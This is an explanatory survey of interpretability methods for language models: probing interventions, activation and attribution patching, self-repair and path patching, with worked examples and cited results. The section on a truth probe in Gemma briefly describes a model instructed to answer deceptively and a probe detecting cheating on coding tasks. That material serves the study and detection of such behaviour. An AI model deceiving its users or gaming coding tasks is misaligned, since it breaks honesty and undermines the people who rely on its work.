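Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose checking the edited state before drawing any conclusion from the output. An intervention should be complete, meaning that it fully changes the encoding of the target concept, and selective, meaning that it leaves other concepts alone. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, the gap between real and random labels, is unrelated.) Canby and colleagues estimate both with extra probes, trained on separate data in which the target concept and the other concept are independent:

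completeness of a removal = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · d(p, uniform)

selectivity = 1 − d(q, q₀) / m

Here p is the probe's distribution over the k values of the target concept after the edit, and q₀ and q are the distributions for the other concept before and after the edit. The distance d between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and m is the largest possible distance from q₀.

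Suppose a probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after grammatical number is removed. This is 0.3 away from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities for another noun's number moved from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability, and here it is about 0.53. Leaving the states unchanged would be perfectly selective, but reliability would be near zero if the concept was clearly encoded.

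They tested the scores on BERT's last layer, using sentences with a second noun between the subject and verb. The target concept was the subject's number, and the other concept was the second noun's number. At its most reliable setting, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A method called AlterRep used the same trained probes, but it pushed the state to the opposite side of their boundaries, from singular to plural or the reverse, instead of deleting the information they detected. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity was 0.72.

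Canby and colleagues conclude that changing a concept's value is a better test than removing it. One reason they give is that every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so no natural state lacks number. This also casts doubt on INLP's low score, because the probes that measured completeness were trained only on natural states, and their confident predictions on edited states may be wrong. Later work has mostly followed their recommendation. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used these scores to compare four methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and all four change a concept's value.

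### Missing a concept that the network uses

Removing a concept can also leave the output unchanged even when the network uses that concept. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, give the example of a state that contains two copies of the same information. Suppose the state is (z, z), where z is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the later layers compute their output from the first copy only. A probe with w = (0, 1) has perfect accuracy, but deleting its direction changes (z, z) to (z, 0). The output stays the same, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network ignores grammatical number.

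Their evidence suggests that BERT stores some information redundantly. They estimated how much information each half of its 768-entry states carries about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half carried 2.2 nats (a unit of information) and the second 2.6, but the whole state carried only 2.7. If the halves held separate information, the total would be close to 4.8.

Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the state from the probe at each training step, so that it couldn't rely on one copy of the grammatical information. They then used the probes to change the encoded grammar rather than delete it. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, they found an effect of grammar that earlier probes had missed.

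INLP works better here than a single projection because its second probe would find the remaining copy. Mean Projection would delete both copies in one step, because the class averages differ along (1, 1). Neither method removes copies at other token positions. Later layers can also rebuild a concept from non-linear traces. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn. Even then, the output may stay unchanged only because other components have compensated for the loss.

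### Brackets and attention

The bracket-matching task lets researchers compare removal with a mechanism they know the network needs. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. The depth is the number of brackets still open, so in "([{}])" it is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 after the successive symbols.

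A linear probe predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 in the basic model. In four harder versions of the task, it explained 71–89% of the variance in depth, but deleting the depth directions did not lower accuracy. Blocking the second-layer attention head from attending to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on pairs at least 10 positions apart by 0.967, compared with only 0.014 for blocking a random position.

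They also deleted directions that encode distance in the tree of nested brackets, and compared the effect with deleting random directions. Deleting two distance directions out of 64 caused no loss, while deleting two random ones caused a loss of 0.197 on average. With eight directions deleted, the loss was 0.015 for distance directions and 0.485 for random ones. The output at that point therefore depends mostly on information outside the directions that the probe found.

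The network may still use depth or distance despite these results. The probes were trained on states from the final block, and by then the second-layer head has already fetched the matching bracket, so a deletion there comes too late to affect the search. Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that the head multiplies together to compute where to attend. The share of attention on the matching bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from about 0.98. They conclude that the attention step probably uses the decoded geometry.

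The size of that effect is harder to interpret because the experiment removed 8 to 32 dimensions from 64-dimensional vectors and compared this with deletions from the residual stream, not with deletions of random directions in the queries and keys. The result still rules out a simple reading of the zero effect on accuracy.

The identity of the matching bracket shows the same dependence on location. A probe on the residual stream identified the bracket with 100% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction there did far less harm than blocking attention to the bracket. The network certainly needs this information, so a small effect from deleting a concept at one location is weak evidence that the concept is unused elsewhere.

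### A truth probe in Gemma

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe's direction into smaller parts to see which affect behaviour. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight Google model, and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

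To split the direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to approximate each state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large fixed set. This one had 16,384 such directions, or features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ in a given state, then

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to small changes in fᵢ. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

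They then deleted features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the state. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from a general breakdown. The gap was narrower on data not used for the rankings, where deleting the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and deleting the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

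Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction itself had an effect, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. Another selection did almost as well without using the model's sensitivity. It chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, taking into account how strongly each one was active, and deleting them flipped 17.6%. Ranking features by alignment alone was the weak method. That failure concerns how to split up a probe, not whether the probe found something that the model uses.

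The approach also depends on how much of the probe's signal the autoencoder preserves. For a different probe, which detected cheating on coding tasks in Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder's approximation preserved only 26% of the signal, so Tiwari and colleagues did not draw causal conclusions from deleting features.

It is less clear that the concept Gemma uses here is truth. In a test on 800 statements, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Gemma's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features carry evidence for "True", so removing them favours "False". Features that made Gemma more likely to answer "True", whatever the statement, would produce the same pattern. Gemma had also answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the deletion, which left few "False" answers to flip. Deletion cannot easily distinguish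 these explanations, because both predict fewer "True" answers. Setting the state to the value it would have for a statement with the opposite truth value could distinguish them, provided Gemma's tendency to answer "True" was the same for both statements.

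## Activation patching: copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching replaces part of a network's state with the corresponding part from the same network's run on a different input. Suppose two inputs differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. If copying the state from one run into the other changes the verb the network produces, the output depends on something in that state that varies with grammatical number. Copying the whole state at a site requires no training, so there is no probe that could learn the task by itself.

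### The procedure

The network runs on a base input, and a source input supplies the state to copy. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Choose a base and a source that have the same number of tokens and differ in one concept, such as "the keys" and "the key".
2. Run the network on the source and store its state at the chosen site, such as the output of one attention head.
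3. Run the network on the base and record the logit difference between two answers, such as "are" and "is".
4. Run the base again, overwrite the state at the site with the stored one, and let the network recompute everything after it.
5. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 3.
6. Repeat for other sites, and average over many pairs.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the largest change one would normally expect:

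effect = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base)

Here LD is the logit difference. An effect of 0 means that the patch left LD unchanged, and an effect of 1 means that it brought LD to its value in the source run.

In the earlier toy network, where the logit difference is 4 times the second entry of the state, patching from "the key" into "the keys" gives:

| What the researcher copies | State after patching | Logit difference | Effect |
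|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.1, 0.9, 2.0) | 3.6 | 0 |
| First entry | (−0.8, 0.9, 2.0) | 3.6 | 0 |
| Second entry | (1.1, −1.0, 2.0) | −4.0 | 1 |
| Whole state | (−0.8, −1.0, 1.5) | −4.0 | 1 |

Copying the first entry flips the number probe's prediction but not the output. Copying the whole state shows that something in it affects the output, but not which part.

Researchers copy one position, head or MLP block at a time, because copying the residual stream at every position after some layer would reproduce the source's output exactly, whatever the network computes. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream at each layer and position before moving on to individual components.

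### Why the two inputs should match

Deleting a state removes everything the network stored there. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", that might include the landmark, the language of the sentence, and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Losing any of these could hurt the answer, so deletion tests whether the state matters but not which concept in it matters. With patching, the researcher can choose which one to change. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using "The Louvre is in" as the source prompt to change the landmark, and an Italian translation to change the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" targets which fact the network recalls. Patching a state has an effect only if the state carries something that differs between the two prompts, so a pair that differs in a single concept tests that concept.

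The copied state is also one that the network computes for some input, so patching avoids Canby and colleagues' objection that removal produces states unlike any natural one.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, built matched pairs of programs to study what language models do when a program's comments or names contradict its code. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two altered versions of each, one with a changed cue (such as "even" to "odd") and one with changed code (such as a 0 to a 1). Every edit kept the token count the same in all four models, so later positions still lined up. When the models predicted a program's output, patching shifted the answer if it was applied at the edited tokens in early layers, a few tokens further along in middle layers, or at the end of the prompt in late layers.

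Matched pairs also help show whether the features behind Gemma-2-9B's "True" and "False" answers encode truth or just a tendency to answer "True", which deletion left open. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the asserted fact. They set two of Gemma's neurons to the values those neurons had on the opposite statement. They then added the margin for "True" on true statements to the margin for "False" on false ones, which cancels any general push towards "True". The total fell from 9.50 to 4.38, so the two neurons carry about half of the effect, and each supports the right answer on both kinds of statement.

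This is better evidence than the deletions gave that the network uses the concept, but it does not show that the concept is truth. Replacing the right city with a wrong one makes a statement false but also less likely to occur in text, and likelihood was one of the properties that caused errors in the lie detectors. Patching copies everything that differs between the two inputs, so it cannot separate the effect of truth from that of likelihood when the inputs differ in both.

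### Noising, denoising and mediation

Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and its altered version "corrupted". Noising copies a state from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, while denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether the clean state is necessary for the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient, and they stress that neither result implies the other.

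They illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. Only denoising the neuron restores it, because restoring the head still leaves the wrong second word. The neuron's clean value already reflects both words, so restoring it shows that the answer passes through the neuron, but not that the neuron computes the answer without earlier components.

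Both procedures come from causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. For example, a drug might act on a disease directly but also cause headaches, leading patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's effect through aspirin is its indirect effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as mediators.

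Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio was 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they used activation patching: they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". Researchers can run a network on the same sentence with and without an intervention, whereas a drug trial can't give the same patient both treatments. In GPT-2 small, on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, patching 10 attention heads had as large an effect as patching all 144.

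In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) popularized the approach as causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of a subject, such as a landmark, then restored one clean state at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They concluded that GPT models recall facts mainly in the middle MLP blocks, at the last token of the subject.

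### How prompts and measures change the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated this experiment on GPT-2 XL. With random noise, they found a clear peak around layer 16, but when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the peak hardly stood out. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states unlike any that occurred in training, though they don't call the original finding an illusion.

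Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from GPT-2 small on the IOI task, which is to complete a sentence with the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does most of this task. It includes three name mover heads, which attend to a name and raise its logit. On clean prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the right name, but after corruption with noise they split it between the two names, at 26% and 21%. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally direct this attention, they fully recovered the right name's logit if the corruption was a swapped name, but only about half of it if the corruption was noise.

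Setting states to zero can work even worse. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for the connections a small model uses to complete Python documentation. The search kept 98 connections when it used states from corrupted prompts and 177 when it used zeros, and the circuit found with zeros matched the model less well. Zeros worked fine on another task, though.

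Even among natural prompts, the choice of edit decides which components show up. Heimersheim and Nanda list several edits to an IOI sentence, including these:

| Edit to "Anna and Ben … Ben" | Example | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| New names, same pattern | Cleo and Dan … Dan | Where the model represents the names |
| The other name repeats | Anna and Ben … Anna | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
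| Three unrelated names | Cleo and Dan … Emil | All components relevant to the task |

Zhang and Nanda detected one of the three name mover heads when they changed only the repeated name, but all three with almost every variant of the method when they changed the first two names instead. An experiment may therefore miss a component simply because the edit doesn't affect it.

The result also depends on how the output is measured. Two heads in the IOI circuit lower the right name's logit, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them, head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11), when they measured probability. In the corrupted run the right name already had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and their threshold for detection was a drop of about 0.027. The logit difference has no such limit. Probability also distorts effect sizes, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the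 probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The logit difference can make a patch that breaks the model look like one that partly restores its behaviour, a problem that is worst in denoising. Suppose the clean logit difference is 4 and the corrupted one is −4. A patch that breaks the model so that both answers get equal logits moves the difference from −4 to 0. The formula gives this patch an effect of 0.5, the same as for one that restores half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

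### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

A more basic objection is that the effect of patching a component depends on the state of everything else. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out what this does to the scores. In a transformer, every component M has a bypass B: the residual stream carries information past it, and so do the other heads in its layer. Let Y(m, b) be the output measure when M has the value m and the bypass has the value b, with 1 for the clean value and 0 for the corrupted one. Noising changes M while the bypass is clean, and denoising changes it while the bypass is corrupted:

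NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)  (noising)

PIE = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)  (denoising)

NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect. (Vig and colleagues used the first name for what is here the second.) Subtracting one from the other leaves the interaction:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

So NIE = PIE + INT, and the two scores agree only if M has the same effect whatever the bypass carries. Three small networks illustrate the possible cases. In each, M and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one.

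| Output | Y(1, 1) | Y(0, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 0) | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network computes its output from M in all three cases, yet one of the two scores is zero for each logical gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that circuit-search methods can't recover a complete OR gate by noising or a complete AND gate by denoising. Most of these methods rely on noising. Before concluding that a network does not use a component, a researcher should at least try both noising and denoising.

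Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that the size of the interaction is at most the distance that the edit moves M, times the distance it moves the bypass, times the maximum curvature of the later computation. For example, AND is the product M × B. If both values fall from 1 to 0.9 instead of to 0, noising gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and denoising gives 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The interaction is only 0.01, because it is the product of the two changes of 0.1.

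Real models show the same dependence on how much the prompts differ. The researchers computed both scores for each attention head and correlated the two rankings.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

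The agreement prompts differ only in one word, which changes from singular to plural, so for this kind of concept it makes little difference which way one patches. But for IOI in GPT-2 medium, the two rankings are largely unrelated.

Using only nearly identical prompts hides components. The IOI circuit includes four induction heads, which help detect that a name has occurred before. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, a name still repeats, and noising ranks none of the four heads among the top 26. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, noising ranks one of the four second.

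Researchers often check their methods on transformers whose weights are compiled from a known algorithm by a program, Tracr. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component and input pair they tested. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation reads both the patched variable and something else that the edit changed. A method that does well on these networks may therefore fail on trained ones.

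The effect of noising one group of components can change sign depending on whether another group is also noised. With the IOI circuit intact, noising all the heads outside it lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by 1.44. If the circuit is already noised, noising those outside heads raises the logit difference by 1.08. No single number describes the outside heads' contribution, because they help the model only when the circuit works and otherwise push it towards the wrong name.

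### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found that when they knocked out the name movers, other heads began to move the name to the output. They called these backup name mover heads. In the simplest picture, the two groups form an OR gate: either can supply the name, so noising one leaves the output mostly unchanged.

The strongest name mover, head 9.9, fits the pattern in the table of gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured its effect as 2.575 by denoising but only 0.294 by noising. In the corrupted run, hardly anything else supplies the right name, so restoring this head helps a great deal. In the clean run, the rest of the network largely makes up for its loss. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also rank lower by noising, between 15th and 128th, than by denoising, between 4th and 12th.

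If the name movers and these four heads formed an OR gate, noising a backup head should also do more harm once the name movers are disabled. For three of the four, the effect changes by at most 0.02, so they may be redundant with something else. The effect of head 10.2 does rise as predicted, from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 goes from harming the right answer (−0.36) to supporting it (+0.24), which also doesn't fit an OR gate.

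Denoising avoids this problem but misses other parts of the circuit. Like one input of an AND gate, the heads that detect a repeated name have a pure indirect effect near zero, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for later heads to act on.

Another remedy is to remove the main components first and then look for heads whose importance grows. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well this separates GPT-2 small's eight documented backup heads from its other heads. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60, not much better than chance. Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed gave 0.94. The procedure depends on knowing which components to remove first.

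### Apparent self-repair

Backup behaviour occurs in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed a layer of attention heads from a language model, a later layer seemed to take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda report that this compensated for roughly 70% of the lost effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. When they removed heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for many of them, but the logits still changed a little.

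The word "self-repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already pulling against the removed one, and that removing it merely releases them. A single deletion can't distinguish these accounts, so they varied the size of the intervention. If a neuron has one activation on the base input and another on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ the partner's value minus the base's. Setting the neuron to v is then a dose of

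λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so the midpoint m is 4 and the difference Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 is a dose of +1, setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2, as ordinary activation patching does, is a dose of −1. Deleting the neuron sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2 and well past the value the false statement produces. The experimenter doesn't choose this dose, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

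In the true-or-false task, one or two neurons in each of four models carried 53–57% of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these core neurons' dose and measured the contribution of later neurons and other single directions, E, at each dose. They fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If a component responded only after enough damage, its effect would stay level at low doses of damage and then bend upward. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A direction with a negative slope works against the core neurons in the intact model and opposes the answer less as their signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the right answer's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 at a large enough dose. Lines fitted to the effects at three doses predicted the effects at two intermediate doses with a median error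 of 9% of each direction's range.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect each followed a line with a negative slope. We would expect such a head to switch from harming to helping, as head 11.2 did.

This explains the cases studied well, but the main experiments cover one task, and the researchers selected directions whose effect on the vocabulary was easy to read. They also acknowledge that the fit does not exclude other smooth curves. Their account differs from that of Rushing and Nanda, who attributed part of self-repair to the normalisation step. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Under both accounts, a noising score understates what the component contributes in the intact network.

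### Estimating patching effects from gradients

Exact patching takes one run for every component and every prompt, and a large model can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects on a prompt from one backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients. If F is the output measure, a is a component's activation and δ is the change that a patch would make, then

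true effect = F(a + δ) − F(a)

estimate = ∇F(a) · δ

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate along the whole of δ. It therefore adds an error of its own to the interaction effects that exact patching already has. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write this error as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, so that δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. They propose adding the first term to the estimate, which requires a second backward pass for each component. For larger changes they divide δ into K equal steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

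With F(a) = a³, a = 1 and δ = 1, the true effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient is 3, so attribution patching gives 3. The second derivative is 6, so the second-order correction adds ½ × 6 = 3 and gives 6. Two steps of 0.5, each with the correction, give 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75, which cuts the error from 1 to 0.25.

Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

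| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction works well in the first two cases. In Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. For factual recall, most of the error remains even after five steps. Its corrupted prompts contained a random token, a much cruder edit than swapping two names.

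Errors of this size can cause a component to be left out of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 helps detect the repeated name and has the 7th largest effect by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, and the correction raises it to 12th. To find such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. The ratio is 1.32 for head 4.11, and they treat anything above 0.3 as suspect. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components.

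The errors come mainly from the part of the network after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of this whole later computation was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. This explains why earlier corrections based on the component alone had limited success.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) reduce attribution patching's errors without using second derivatives. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so they patch a small sample of components exactly and add the median error to the estimates for the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17–26% less error than using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. A component also tends to have similar errors on different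 prompts for the same task, so they learn each attention head's average error from earlier prompts and use it to correct estimates on new ones. This cut the error in the heads' estimated average effects on factual completion by 75–79%, without any exact patches on the new prompts.

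## Path patching: testing which routes carry the information

Patching a component changes what every later component reads from it. If the output changes, something downstream depends on that component, but the experiment doesn't show what. In the IOI task, an attention head could raise the right name's logit by writing the name into the residual stream, or by making a later head attend to the right name. Activation patching would give both heads a high score. Path patching can distinguish them because it changes the information sent along some routes and keeps the others unchanged.

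### Giving every route its own input

Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 for routes between attention heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes from input to output. Their running example has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

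The input can reach the output through both layers, through either layer alone, or directly. These four routes share some of their computation, since f₁ and the final sum both read f₀(x). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy the shared parts until each route has its own input:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are equal, this gives the same output as G. But a researcher can now feed the source input to one route and the base input to the rest. Suppose f₀(x) = 2x, f₁(a) = a², the base input is 1 and the source input is 2.

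| What receives the source input | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| The route through f₀ into f₁ | (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 28 |
| Everything f₁ reads | (4 + 2)² + 2 + 1 | 39 |
| f₀, for everything that reads it | (4 + 1)² + 4 + 1 | 30 |
| The whole input | (4 + 2)² + 4 + 2 | 42 |

Ordinary activation patching of f₀ raises the output from 12 to 30. Path patching shows that 16 of those 18 points pass through f₁ and the other 2 go straight to the output.

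Path patching in a real transformer doesn't require building the copies. To test the route from one head to a later one, Wang and colleagues run the base input with the earlier head set to its source value and all other heads frozen at their base values. They save the later head's resulting input, then run the base input again, replacing only that input. Freezing the other heads blocks any route that passes through them. They don't freeze the MLP blocks, so a "direct" route between two heads may still pass through those blocks.

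### Scoring a claim about routes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues start from a claim that certain routes are important for a behaviour and the rest are not. They feed the source input to all the supposedly unimportant routes, so a change in the output counts against the claim. With δ as a measure of the difference between two outputs, they define

average unexplained effect (AUE) = average of δ(base output, patched output)

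average total effect (ATE) = average of δ(base output, source output)

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

Suppose someone claims that only the two routes through f₁ matter in the example. Feeding the source input to the other two routes gives 9 + 4 + 2 = 15, which is 3 away from the base output. Replacing the whole input changes the output by 30, so the claim explains 1 − 3/30 = 90% of the effect. A bad claim can score below zero, because patching only some routes can change the output more than replacing the whole input does.

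All the unimportant routes receive the same source input. If three components compute the same quantity and a later one averages their outputs, a single source input gives an average that the network could produce on its own, while three different inputs could give one that never occurs naturally.

### Routes into an induction head

After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high probability because "athan" followed "N" earlier. Elhage and colleagues explained this behaviour, called induction, with two attention heads. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. A later induction head finds a position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position to the output.

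An induction head has three inputs, the query, keys and values, which could come from different places. The head attends to earlier positions whose keys match the current position's query, and copies their values. In the simplest version of the explanation, queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and keys come from the previous-token head.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this version on a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. They measured its next-token loss on ordinary web text. A score of 0% means the claim is no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

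| Routes counted as important | Values (%) | Queries (%) | Keys (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 64.1 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 28.2 |
| Plus the same tokens through any first-layer head | 86.2 | 72.6 | 55.8 | 48.6 |

The simplest version explains just over a quarter of the effect. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, so their outputs contain a transformed copy of that position's token. The induction heads seem to use these copies as well as the original embeddings, and including these routes raises the share explained to 48.6%.

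The keys hardly improved, which suggested that the induction heads also match tokens further back. Allowing queries and keys to depend on the last three tokens raised the total to 55.2%.

To find out what was still missing, the researchers looked at which tokens the patched model predicted worse than the original did. Many were pieces of names that had already appeared, such as "Newport". They concluded that one of the two induction heads also promotes tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. The unexplained effect was 0.219 out of a total of 0.907 on tokens where induction helps, and 0.777 out of 1.444 on uncommon tokens that had occurred before. Adding the routes this head needs to recognise such tokens brought the proportion explained to 73.5%.

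A claim that counts more routes as important can reach a high score more easily, because fewer routes are left to patch. A claim that counts every route as important explains 100% by definition. The 73.5% is therefore partly due to the claim being less specific, although the added routes are still a small share of the total and each was added for a reason.

### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

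Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Their source sentences had three unrelated names, so patching a route that carries information about the right answer should lower the logit difference. They started at the output and worked backwards:

1. **Routes into the logits.** Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive effects. These are the name movers. The researchers computed what each would write if it attended only to a given name, and that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
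2. **Routes into the name movers' queries.** Four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered most. They attend to the second mention of the repeated name, and patching them made the name movers attend more to that name. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the second clause.
3. **Routes into the S-inhibition heads' values.** These come from heads that act at the second mention. Duplicate token heads attend to the first mention of the same name, and induction heads attend to the token just after it.
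4. **Routes into the induction heads' keys.** These come mainly from two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

In "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave a drink to", the early heads detect that "Ben" is repeated, the S-inhibition heads bring this information to the end of the sentence, and the name movers then attend less to "Ben" and copy "Anna".

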